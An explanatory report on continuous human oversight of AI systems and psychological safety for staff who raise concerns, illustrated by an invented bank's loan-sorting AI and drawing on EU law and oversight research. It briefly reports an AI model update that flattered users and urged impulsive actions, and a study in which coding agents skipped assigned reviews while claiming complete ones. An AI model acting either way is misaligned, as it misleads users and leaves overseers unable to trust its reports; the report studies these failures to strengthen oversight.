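# Continuous human oversight of AI systems and psychological safety for staff who raise risks

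## What oversight and speaking up are, and why each needs the other

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system while it is in use and can correct, override or stop it. Speaking up means telling others at work about a problem or an idea. Organisational researchers call this "voice", and they call choosing to keep a problem to oneself "silence". Engineers and regulators have done most of the work on oversight, while psychologists and management researchers have done most of the work on voice. In a company that uses AI, both subjects concern the same few people, who see what the system does all day and may or may not tell someone about it.

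### A bank that sorts 10,000 applications a day

From here on, this report uses an invented bank as its example. The bank receives 10,000 loan applications a day, and an AI system sorts them. In this system, a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) extracts figures such as monthly income from the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload. A scoring model uses those figures to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The system then approves the application, declines it, or refers it to a loan officer.

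The bank bought this system from a software company, so in the terms of the EU's AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, a provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A bank that built its own system would be both provider and deployer.

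The provider's development team trains the models and ships updates. At the bank, a small team of overseers re-reads 200 finished decisions each day and can overturn any of them. The manager above them, in this case a head of lending, can take the system out of use and is also responsible for how many loans the bank makes.

A concern is one person's belief that something may be wrong. An overseer who suspects that applicants on weekly wages fare badly has a concern, whether or not she tells anyone and whether or not she is right. An incident is an event in which the system harmed somebody or could have. In practice, the two can be harder to tell apart. The AI Act uses the term "serious incident" only for malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations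 that protect fundamental rights. One misread payslip probably wouldn't qualify, but a system that turned away applicants of one ethnic group might.

Outside that legal category, usage is loose. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It records complaints that "AI incident" lacks a clear definition, and describes practitioners who did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

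Lending is a realistic setting for oversight and speaking up. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that Earnest Operations had failed to mitigate the risk that its AI underwriting models would disproportionately harm non-white and non-citizen applicants. Earnest settled, and in the published agreement it admitted none of the allegations.

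### Why a test before release is not enough

US bank regulators would want someone to keep monitoring the system even if the provider had tested it before selling it and the bank had tested it again, both honestly and well. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, says that material risk can remain after rigorous validation and describes monitoring that continues as clients, products and markets change. The guidance is not binding. It also excludes generative AI, so at the invented bank it would cover the scoring model but not the part that reads the payslips.

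Applicants change, for one thing. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on 134,804 loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013, then applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models still ranked borrowers by risk roughly correctly, but the probabilities they predicted were too low. A bank that approved everyone with a predicted risk below 15% would by 2016 have been lending to people whose real risk was higher, while its ranking accuracy stayed flat. Shifting all the predictions by a single constant removed much of the error, but calculating that constant requires the 2016 outcomes. Shoeibi and colleagues used only one dataset and could not identify the cause of the shift.

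Those outcomes also come late. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, point out that lenders commonly define a default as a payment 90 days overdue within twelve months of paying out the loan, so a model's newest training data are a year old when it is first used. Any later check on results has the same delay. The bank would sort 3.65 million applications before its first day's loans had run for twelve months, and it would never learn whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. During that first year, what the overseers see in individual files is some of the best evidence the bank has.

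The system also changes, so a deployer who tested one version may soon be running another. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

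People also find new uses for AI systems. OpenAI noticed that many more users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, a use that had not been a primary focus of its safety work. At the bank, branch staff might start using the risk score to set credit limits or to decide whom to phone first about a late payment, although nobody had tested it for either purpose.

That leaves failures too rare for a test to catch, where the arithmetic is worth doing in full. Say that the language model mistakes a weekly payslip for a monthly one in one application out of 1,000. The applicant's income then looks less than a quarter of its true size, and the system declines the loan. The provider tested 1,000 applications. Each had a 0.999 chance of coming through without the fault, so the chance that all of them did is

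(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The fault never appears in more than a third of such tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives expected failures as the number of queries times the probability of failure. For the bank, that is 10,000 × 0.001, or ten a day. A day with no misread payslips would occur about once in sixty years.

A larger test helps up to a point. A test of about 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one application in 1,000. For a fault that affects one in 100,000, the same chance requires about 300,000 cases, and the bank would still run into that fault every ten days on average. These figures assume that the test cases are drawn at random from real applications and that the tester recognises the fault when it appears. If the provider built its test from the files of salaried office workers,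 the test might contain no weekly payslips, and adding more cases from those files would not reveal the problem.

The gap is far wider for language models in general use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployments that handle billions a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers often start with a model that frequently produces undesirable answers and train it until those answers become improbable. The model can still produce them, but tests seldom catch them.

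Better tests can narrow this gap. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to draw out a given bad answer, then extrapolate from the worst queries to much larger numbers of queries. They used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is a real improvement on counting failures, but the tester has to name the bad behaviour beforehand, and in the example nobody at the provider had thought of weekly payslips. Some surprises also come from the model's surroundings rather than the model, which is why *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for audits after deployment as well as before.

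Continuous oversight requires only that checks go on for as long as the system runs, not that a person watch every decision. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about the cost of comprehensive monitoring. Rao and colleagues cite the worry that humans cannot keep up with a fast system at scale, and they list how often to check as an open question.

### From a fault to its correction

For the payslip fault to end, five things have to happen. Someone notices that a decision looks wrong. Someone understands why, and sees that it will recur. That person tells somebody else. A person with influence over the system hears the warning and takes it seriously. Then someone acts. The developers could correct the payslip reader, the bank could send weekly-paid applicants to a loan officer, or the head of lending could switch the system off.

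The error is already hard to notice. The overseers re-read 200 of the 10,000 decisions, so they see a misread payslip about once every five days, and the case looks like any other refusal. The applicants are unlikely to help, because they see only the rejection, not the wrong figure behind it.

The team comes across about six such files a month, spread over several people. Each overseer overturns the decision, feels the job is done and moves on. To understand the fault, they would need a shared log of overturned decisions and access to the income figure that the language model extracted. They may not be able to see that figure. The US regulators warn that vendors may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary.

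An overseer who spots the pattern may still keep it to herself because she is not certain, the provider's test results were good, and the last colleague who asked for a pause was blamed for the backlog. Whether she speaks up depends largely on psychological safety, a belief shared by a team's members that the team is safe for interpersonal risks such as admitting an error or objecting. Organisations hold back too. Workshop participants told NIST that companies lack incentives to report incidents.

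If she does tell, her warning may still be dismissed. The provider's support desk might close her ticket because the test score has not moved, or the head of lending might trust healthy averages over one employee's impression. Something similar happened with the GPT-4o update. Before the launch, OpenAI's formal evaluations generally looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers told it that the model "felt" slightly off. They had not quite identified the problem. Their worry was more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI considered their view, launched anyway based on the user data, and later described this as the wrong call. The mistake therefore did not come from testers being unwilling to speak. This is OpenAI's own account and lacks the testers' version, but it is easier to believe because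 it is an admission against the company's interest.

After the release, the same company responded quickly. It completed the rollout on a Friday, watched early use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day. It could do this because it still had the earlier version and had people with the authority to restore it.

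The bank may have neither. Suppose the head of lending believes the overseer, but the contract lets only the provider change the software, nobody has written a procedure for a suspension, and the bank has too few loan officers to handle 10,000 applications by hand. One workshop participant told NIST that it was unclear what the plan was after somebody detected an anomaly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about far larger dangers, likewise says that detection without usable authority to intervene may leave the hazard in place.

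Wherever the chain breaks, the system goes on refusing ten applicants a day, 300 in a month. Small weaknesses add up quickly. In a made-up example where each of the five links independently holds 90% of the time, a fault is corrected only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Perfect detection would raise that only to 66%. Real links are not independent, and a weak one can weaken the others. An overseer who expects nobody to listen has less reason to tell anyone about a fault and, after a while, less reason to look closely.

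### What tools can do and what people have to do

Noticing and understanding a problem depend heavily on tools, such as sampling, logs and access to the system's inputs, but tools can't replace an overseer's attention and knowledge of lending. Telling someone requires a place to send the warning, but otherwise depends on whether a person is willing to send it. Being heard depends on whether someone else, usually someone senior, is willing to take bad news from a person whose account is less tidy than a chart. Action requires both a working switch and a person ready to accept the consequences of using it.

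The US regulators' guidance has a term that covers most of this, "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. Oversight in this sense takes more than watching. If the bank spends its whole budget on better dashboards, an overseer who fears blame for the backlog is no more likely to report what they show her. Encouraging her to speak up also does little good if she can see only final decisions and has nothing solid to report.

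Some safeguards work without anyone speaking up at the moment of failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that enforced permissions and automatic containment can prevent some harmful actions without anyone identifying each one. The bank could have a rule that sends an application to a loan officer whenever the income on the payslip is far below the deposits in the applicant's bank statement. That would catch most of the misread payslips. But someone has to think of the rule first, most likely an overseer who has seen the files and told the developers.

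## What counts as effective human oversight

The payslip fault could run for months at the invented bank, even though most people would say the bank has human oversight. Having overseers therefore doesn't prove that oversight works. Researchers and EU lawmakers have both tried to say what would prove it, and their answers partly overlap.

### Oversight, testing, auditing and automated monitoring

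*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence how it operates or what effects it has. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate. An organisation has to give somebody the job and train them for it. A branch clerk who happens to notice a strange refusal helps the bank, but the bank can't rely on her being there next time.

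Overseers follow the live system and change what happens to loan applicants when it goes wrong. Testing, auditing and automated monitoring help them, but these are separate jobs. A tester runs the system on chosen cases, usually before release, and no one is granted or refused a loan as a result. An auditor reviews the past work of a system, or of the company around it, and reports findings to someone else, who may or may not act on them. Monitoring software can count refusals and raise an alarm when the rate jumps, but a person still has to judge whether the jump is a problem.

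The two papers disagree about which work counts as oversight. Sterz and colleagues exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when the person overseeing the system also does that work. Gaube and colleagues include a developer who watches how a system behaves over many cases and eventually retrains it. Their wider definition fits the bank better, because the payslip fault will end permanently only when someone changes the software or how the bank uses it. It still needs a limit, which Gaube and colleagues set by making risk reduction the goal of oversight. A developer is therefore overseeing the system when she checks whether it wrongly refuses weekly-paid applicants, but not when she checks its accuracy only to reduce the bank's losses.

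### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on oversight often classify it by how closely a person is involved in each decision. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. A human in command decides whether to use the system, for what purposes, and within what limits.

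The bank has all of these forms of oversight at once. A loan officer is in the loop for applications that the system refers to them. The overseers are on the loop, although they read decisions after the system has made them. The head of lending is in command.

Requiring human approval of every decision is not necessarily the safest of these arrangements, because reviewers may not have time to check each one properly. If a proper check takes five minutes, the bank's 10,000 daily applications need 833 hours of work a day, or more than 100 full-time staff. With only ten reviewers, each would have 1,000 files in an eight-hour day, or about 29 seconds per file. The bank could truthfully say that a human approved every loan, but those approvals would provide very little oversight.

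### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and ask what a person would need to achieve that. They claim that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

An overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or the effects it has. How much she needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options" that only seem to give control, such as a broken stop button or interventions that nobody in the workplace takes into account.

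Epistemic access is their term for knowing enough about the situation. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what effect that would have. Her knowledge can have gaps as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. At the bank, an overseer who sees only "declined" and a risk score doesn't know enough to catch a misread payslip.

An overseer has self-control if she can choose any of the available actions and then carry it out. Someone badly short of sleep may lack it, and so may an alert, well-meaning person whose job is so dull that her mind wanders. This mind-wandering gets worse over months of use.

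Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour. He has power, knowledge and self-control, but he makes the outcome worse. Ordinary conflicts of interest can do damage too, as with a manager they describe who must keep a hiring system fair but also invite only the best-looking candidates to interview.

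Power, knowledge and self-control together are also roughly what philosophers require before they hold someone morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues therefore reduce their account to a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

If the bank gives an overseer no usable way to intervene, or hides what she needs to know, she can't be effective, and it would be unfair to blame her for the harm. Gaube and colleagues describe how organisations can make individual overseers scapegoats for failures that designers or managers are responsible for.

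There is some evidence that removing someone's power to act can also weaken her sense that she understands the situation. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study built around a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. The study measured how people felt, which may differ from what they knew.

The conditions don't settle how much is enough for a given use. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and keep words like "sufficient" vague on purpose. They also list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers, from stop buttons to exhaustion, but say that linking some of these factors to the conditions will take considerable empirical research. Accountability, for example, could help or hinder, because an overseer who must explain her decisions may pay closer attention but may also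 let a bad decision stand to avoid filing a report for overriding it.

### Errors an overseer can find and actions that work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* came out of a week-long seminar in mid-2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It builds on the four conditions, and two of its 20 authors, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also worked on the 2024 paper, so agreement between the papers is weak evidence that either is right. The newer paper is more useful for finding out where a particular arrangement fails.

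Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In error detection, she has to spot a bad output herself and decide whether to override it. In synergy, she corrects the errors, leaves good outputs unchanged, and may do better with the system than either would alone. The bank's referrals are a handover, while the payslip fault calls for error detection because the system doesn't detect that it has misread anything.

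Effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions have any effect. Gaube and colleagues further divide monitoring into three requirements: the relevant clue has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. "Epistemic access" covers all three, but each calls for a different remedy. If the overseer's screen doesn't show the income figure that the language model extracted, training won't help. If the figure appears in small print among forty others, the bank needs a better screen. An overseer who sees a monthly income of 600 euros and takes the applicant for a part-time worker needs to learn how the system fails.

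Besides a button to press, an overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a correct understanding of the situation. The intervention must also be feasible given the time, effort and cost involved. At the bank, the shortage of loan officers limits how long anyone could leave the system off.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers, often developers, look at many cases and change the system or how people use it. Compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. Someone who finds a risk they can't fix passes it to another layer. In the payslip case, the bank's overseers would report the fault to the provider's developers.

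Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form that organisations can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. We can't tell from this exercise whether organisations that use the form prevent more harm. The framework's authors also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents, and that developers may have to build in limits before release.

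How overseers experience the job also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which they asked 12 computer scientists and psychologists with experience of marking student work to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking everything again and comparing their marks with the system's. They found this inefficient and often frustrating, and all four groups came to think that checking a subset was more realistic. They proposed looking at answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and students who had narrowly failed.

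One participant said the layout of the answers had made her return to her old marking habits. Participants wanted the screen to show what their role was, how the AI reached its marks and where it was weak. They also wanted the work to feel meaningful and some contact with others doing it. Two groups designed screens without an accept-or-reject choice for each test, because that choice encourages people to re-mark everything.

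Faas and colleagues used these results and research on job design to draw up twelve points for designers to consider, such as showing overseers the effect of their interventions and letting them choose what to review. Some of the points conflict. Several participants wanted the AI to behave like a friendly colleague, but the researchers caution that this might make overseers more biased. The study involved only 12 people aged 20 to 32 and one short task, so it can suggest design ideas but can't show which way of checking catches the most errors.

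It does show how an overseer's aims affect where she looks. One participant wanted to keep students from failing because of an AI mistake, so he looked for marks that were too low. Another concentrated on full marks and felt bad about taking points away. If a bank talks to its overseers only about bad loans, they will probably study approvals and miss the misread payslips, which are all among the refusals.

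### What EU law asks for, and from when

The AI Act imposes its oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

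The article then lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
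- intervene or bring the system to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

The law is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which can pick a person out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum when other law treats the double check as disproportionate. For other systems, Article 14 does not specify how many decisions a person must look at.

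Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So at the bank, the software company must supply a way to override a decision, and the bank must find someone fit to use it. If the bank gives the job to an untrained temp, it has not met its obligation, however good the system is.

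Sterz and colleagues compared Article 14 with their four conditions shortly before the Act became law, using a list that matches the current one. Most of the list fits the conditions. Overriding and stopping a system correspond to causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpreting it correspond to epistemic access. Article 26(2) supports both epistemic access and causal power. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, because the law mostly regulates conduct rather than motives.

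They also noticed that the list covers a system's output but never mentions its input. This is a serious gap for the bank, because an overseer could interpret the score exactly as the provider intended and still not notice that the system had misread a payslip. The bank could fairly argue that the overseer needs to see the extracted income to understand the system's limits, but the text doesn't settle the question.

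None of this binds the bank yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date did not move, so other parts of the law already apply.

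The details will come partly from a European standard that is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it as prEN 18229-3, "Human oversight". DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026, with public comments due by 7 October. Older guides can confuse readers because the plan has changed. In February, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described a single document, EN 18229-1, that would cover logging, transparency and oversight, but by May Part 1 covered only logging.

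The draft's contents page, which DIN has also published, is considerably more concrete than Article 14. It sorts oversight measures by when a person gets involved: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, or continuous monitoring. It has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. Other headings cover how quickly someone must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and how to test for automation bias.

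Comments on the draft may not change its first edition, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up their AI standards. If a draft gets a positive result in the enquiry and skips the formal vote, they deal with the comments in the next version. Sterz and colleagues explain that following a finished standard would create only a presumption of compliance, so a court could still find that the oversight in a particular case was ineffective.

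### Three hard cases

A bank might let its reviewers overturn any decision but require a written report each time and mark them down if they read fewer than 40 files a day. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option from a real option that is merely unattractive, so on their account a reviewer at this bank keeps her causal power. The quota may leave her too little time to understand a file, which weakens her epistemic access. The report and the bad mark affect her intentions by giving her a reason to let doubtful decisions through.

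Under the formula, she can still be morally responsible, and part of the defect lies in her motives, even though the bank created the penalty. Sterz and colleagues do allow a deployer to share responsibility, but Gaube and colleagues handle the case better because they count the effort and cost of intervening as part of whether an intervention is feasible. Her oversight, effective on quiet days, may fail on busy ones. The bank could test this by slipping files with known errors into her queue and comparing how many she overturns on quiet and busy days. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) mentions penalties for overseers, though a lawyer could fairly argue that someone who loses pay for doing the job lacks the "necessary support".

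The case is easier to judge when someone has a stop button but can't interpret the system's output, at least if that person works alone. She may never press the button, or she may press it when she shouldn't, leave the loan officers with thousands of files, and hesitate the next time. The provider may have met the stop-button requirement, but the bank has failed its own duty if it chose someone without the necessary competence. How much she needs to understand depends on the danger. For example, anyone can see that a robot arm is about to hit a colleague.

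Effectiveness is harder to judge when people share the task, as they do at the bank. The overseers who read the files can't stop the system, and the head of lending, who can, doesn't read them. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for an individual, and by that definition nobody at the bank is effective against a fault in the system as a whole. Yet the arrangement could work well if the overseers told the head of lending what they saw and he believed them. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by treating oversight as something an organisation can distribute. Effectiveness then depends on people talking to each other, which nobody can check by inspecting the button or the screen.

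The team that reviews only a daily sample doesn't see 98% of the bank's applicants. No one oversees the individual decisions about those applicants, and the bank shouldn't claim otherwise. A sample can still be enough to oversee the system as a whole, depending on how common the fault is and what the team does with its findings.

Suppose five overseers each read 40 files a day, and nobody suspects a pattern until they have seen three misread payslips. An overseer working alone finds one about every 25 days, so it takes 75 days to see three. By then the system has wrongly refused around 750 people. If all five record what they overturn in a shared log, the team sees three cases in about 15 days, after 150 wrongful refusals, without the bank hiring anyone or reading more files. But if a fault affects only one application in 100,000, even the shared log would take about 500 days to get its first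 example.

Choosing files better helps much more than reviewing a bigger sample. Sterz and colleagues suggest software that selects which outputs a person should review, and the markers in the workshops did something similar by hand when they turned to the extreme and borderline cases. Suppose the bank picks 100 applications a day for review by comparing income with account deposits, and these include nine of the ten misread payslips. The team would find nine a day instead of one every five days, with half the reading. The bank would do well to spend the time it saves on files picked at random, which still give an overseer a chance of finding a fault that nobody has thought of.

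## Why oversight weakens over months of use

An overseer at the bank may do the job well in her first week, when she is curious and compares every decision with the payslip behind it. After six months she has read about 5,000 files, and perhaps five of them contained a misread payslip. By then she may pay less attention and trust the system more. She may also have learned to click through alerts, lost some of her skill at judging loans, and begun to doubt that her corrections change anything. Pilots and plant operators had these problems long before banks used AI.

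### Rare faults and wandering attention

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and asked them to respond to occasional double steps. During a two-hour watch, they missed more of them after roughly the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

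Mackworth measured a decline within one sitting, which a rest can largely undo, so his result can't by itself explain a decline over months. The closest evidence on the longer decline comes from Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant worked through exercises with 159 students. Each week, every tutor had to read at least five of the anonymised conversations and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. A researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the team ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

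The tutors had a manageable workload and plenty of freedom in how they did it, but they still described the work as boring, tiring and tedious. One reached the point of not wanting to read any more, and the tutors brought the task up less and less in the weekly meetings. Faas and colleagues distinguish this from live monitoring, where attention drifts because nothing happens. People who review finished conversations always have something to read, but it is much the same each time. The bank's overseers are in the same position as the tutors because they re-read finished decisions.

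The study had eight participants, too few to show how common this is. It is good evidence that the job goes stale over a few months. But nobody counted how many bad answers the tutors caught in week two and in week twelve, so it is still an inference that overseers catch fewer errors once the job goes stale.

### Trusting work that looks right

Evidence on missed errors comes from a much shorter experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself, did the initial work. In each round it delivered one correct program, one with an error that made it fail the automatic checks, and one that passed the checks despite a hidden error. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered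 only basic functionality.

In the first round, participants found and fixed 10 of 36 hidden errors (28%). After seeing how their first three programs had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round. They usually didn't know when they had missed an error. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 hidden-error tasks, they did some checking beyond what the task required, but often they re-ran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own work. One program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill, so a test without a refund would never expose the fault. An overseer at the bank makes the same mistake if she confirms that a risk score is above the cut-off for refusal but doesn't notice that it is above the cut-off because the system misread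 the applicant's income.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite this experiment and attribute the misses to generic checks that produced no evidence of the fault. That explanation fits 34 of the 43 misses. In the other nine, the participant had evidence of the fault on the screen but misread it or failed to repair the program. Asking the agent to check itself seems to be a weak substitute. Wang and colleagues also report that coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs, and in most of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

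Seeing a program fail did seem to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a program that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If something similar happens at the bank, where dozens of sound decisions separate one bad one from the next, the alertness that follows a scandal would fade within hours.

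Something similar happens outside the laboratory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards, using shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its stated plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. Another felt safer when two different agents agreed, but agents can agree because they draw on the same faulty source.

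It's debatable how much of this is automation bias. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, and the developers did adjust their checking to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent work unsupervised on throwaway prototypes. A participant in the 36-person experiment likewise said they would check more in a serious case than in the experiment's tasks, which felt unimportant. Some of what looks like bias in a laboratory is therefore a sensible way to save time. But it works only if people can tell which cases are safe to skim, and the confidence ratings suggest they often can't. In lending, skimming also saves time for the reviewer, while the applicant is the one who may be refused.

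### A monitor that cries wolf

Suppose the bank buys software that flags suspicious decisions, and its reviewers work through the flags. Of the 10,000 decisions a day, 1% are wrong, counting faults of every kind. The monitor flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones:

- real faults flagged: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- false alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- total: 575 flags a day

About one flag in seven is real. At two minutes each, the flags take 19 hours a day, about half the working time of five overseers. At five minutes each, the time assumed earlier for a proper check, they would take 48 hours. Five people have only 40, so the bank's staffing in effect requires its overseers to skim.

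How much that costs depends on how many of the real faults they recognise when they see them:

faults caught = decisions × share wrong × share flagged × share recognised

If reviewers recognise 90% of the real faults flagged, they catch 72 a day. If months of false alarms bring that down to 60%, they catch 48, so 24 more wrong decisions go through each day, or about 720 a month. The head of lending may see no change on the dashboard, because the team still clears 575 flags a day. The monitor misses another 20 faults a day in either case.

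A better system makes the reviewers' job worse. Suppose the provider removes nine-tenths of the faults, leaving ten wrong decisions a day. The monitor now flags eight of them and raises about 500 false alarms. The workload has barely fallen, to 17 hours, and only one flag in 63 is real. Applicants are much better off, but a reviewer could check flags all morning without finding a fault, much like Mackworth's volunteers watching the dial.

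All of these figures are invented, including the fall from 90% to 60%. Neither the tutors nor the programmers faced a stream of false alarms, so the bank can't use their experience to predict how fast recognition would drop.

### Skills that nobody practises

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, described another problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice, but still depends on them when something unusual happens. At the bank, a loan officer who once assessed every application now gets only the referrals. A loan officer hired after the system arrived may never have assessed an ordinary loan from scratch, yet she has to judge whether the system did it properly.

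Skill matters for catching errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom used them.

It is less certain that overseers lose skill. One regular user told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding had become rusty because AI now generated all of it. Several developers in the Microsoft study found code they had not written harder to review, and one spent a surprisingly long time on a font size change. These are people's impressions, and nobody tested the same person before and after months of delegation. A few of the tutors, by contrast, said that they learned something they could use in their own teaching from reading the assistant's conversations.

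### Responsible without much influence

The tutors complained about repetition, but they also couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. The lecturer wanted to judge its quality before letting it alter what students saw, so the feedback changed the assistant only once, in week nine. Seven of the eight tutors raised this uncertainty in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. One asked whether anyone would value the reviews at all.

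The tutors also didn't know what the assistant was supposed to do. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can fix this, because somebody in charge has to decide what the assistant ought to do. The bank has the same problem if nobody has said how large a difference between payslip and deposits counts as an error, since two careful overseers could then treat identical applicants differently.

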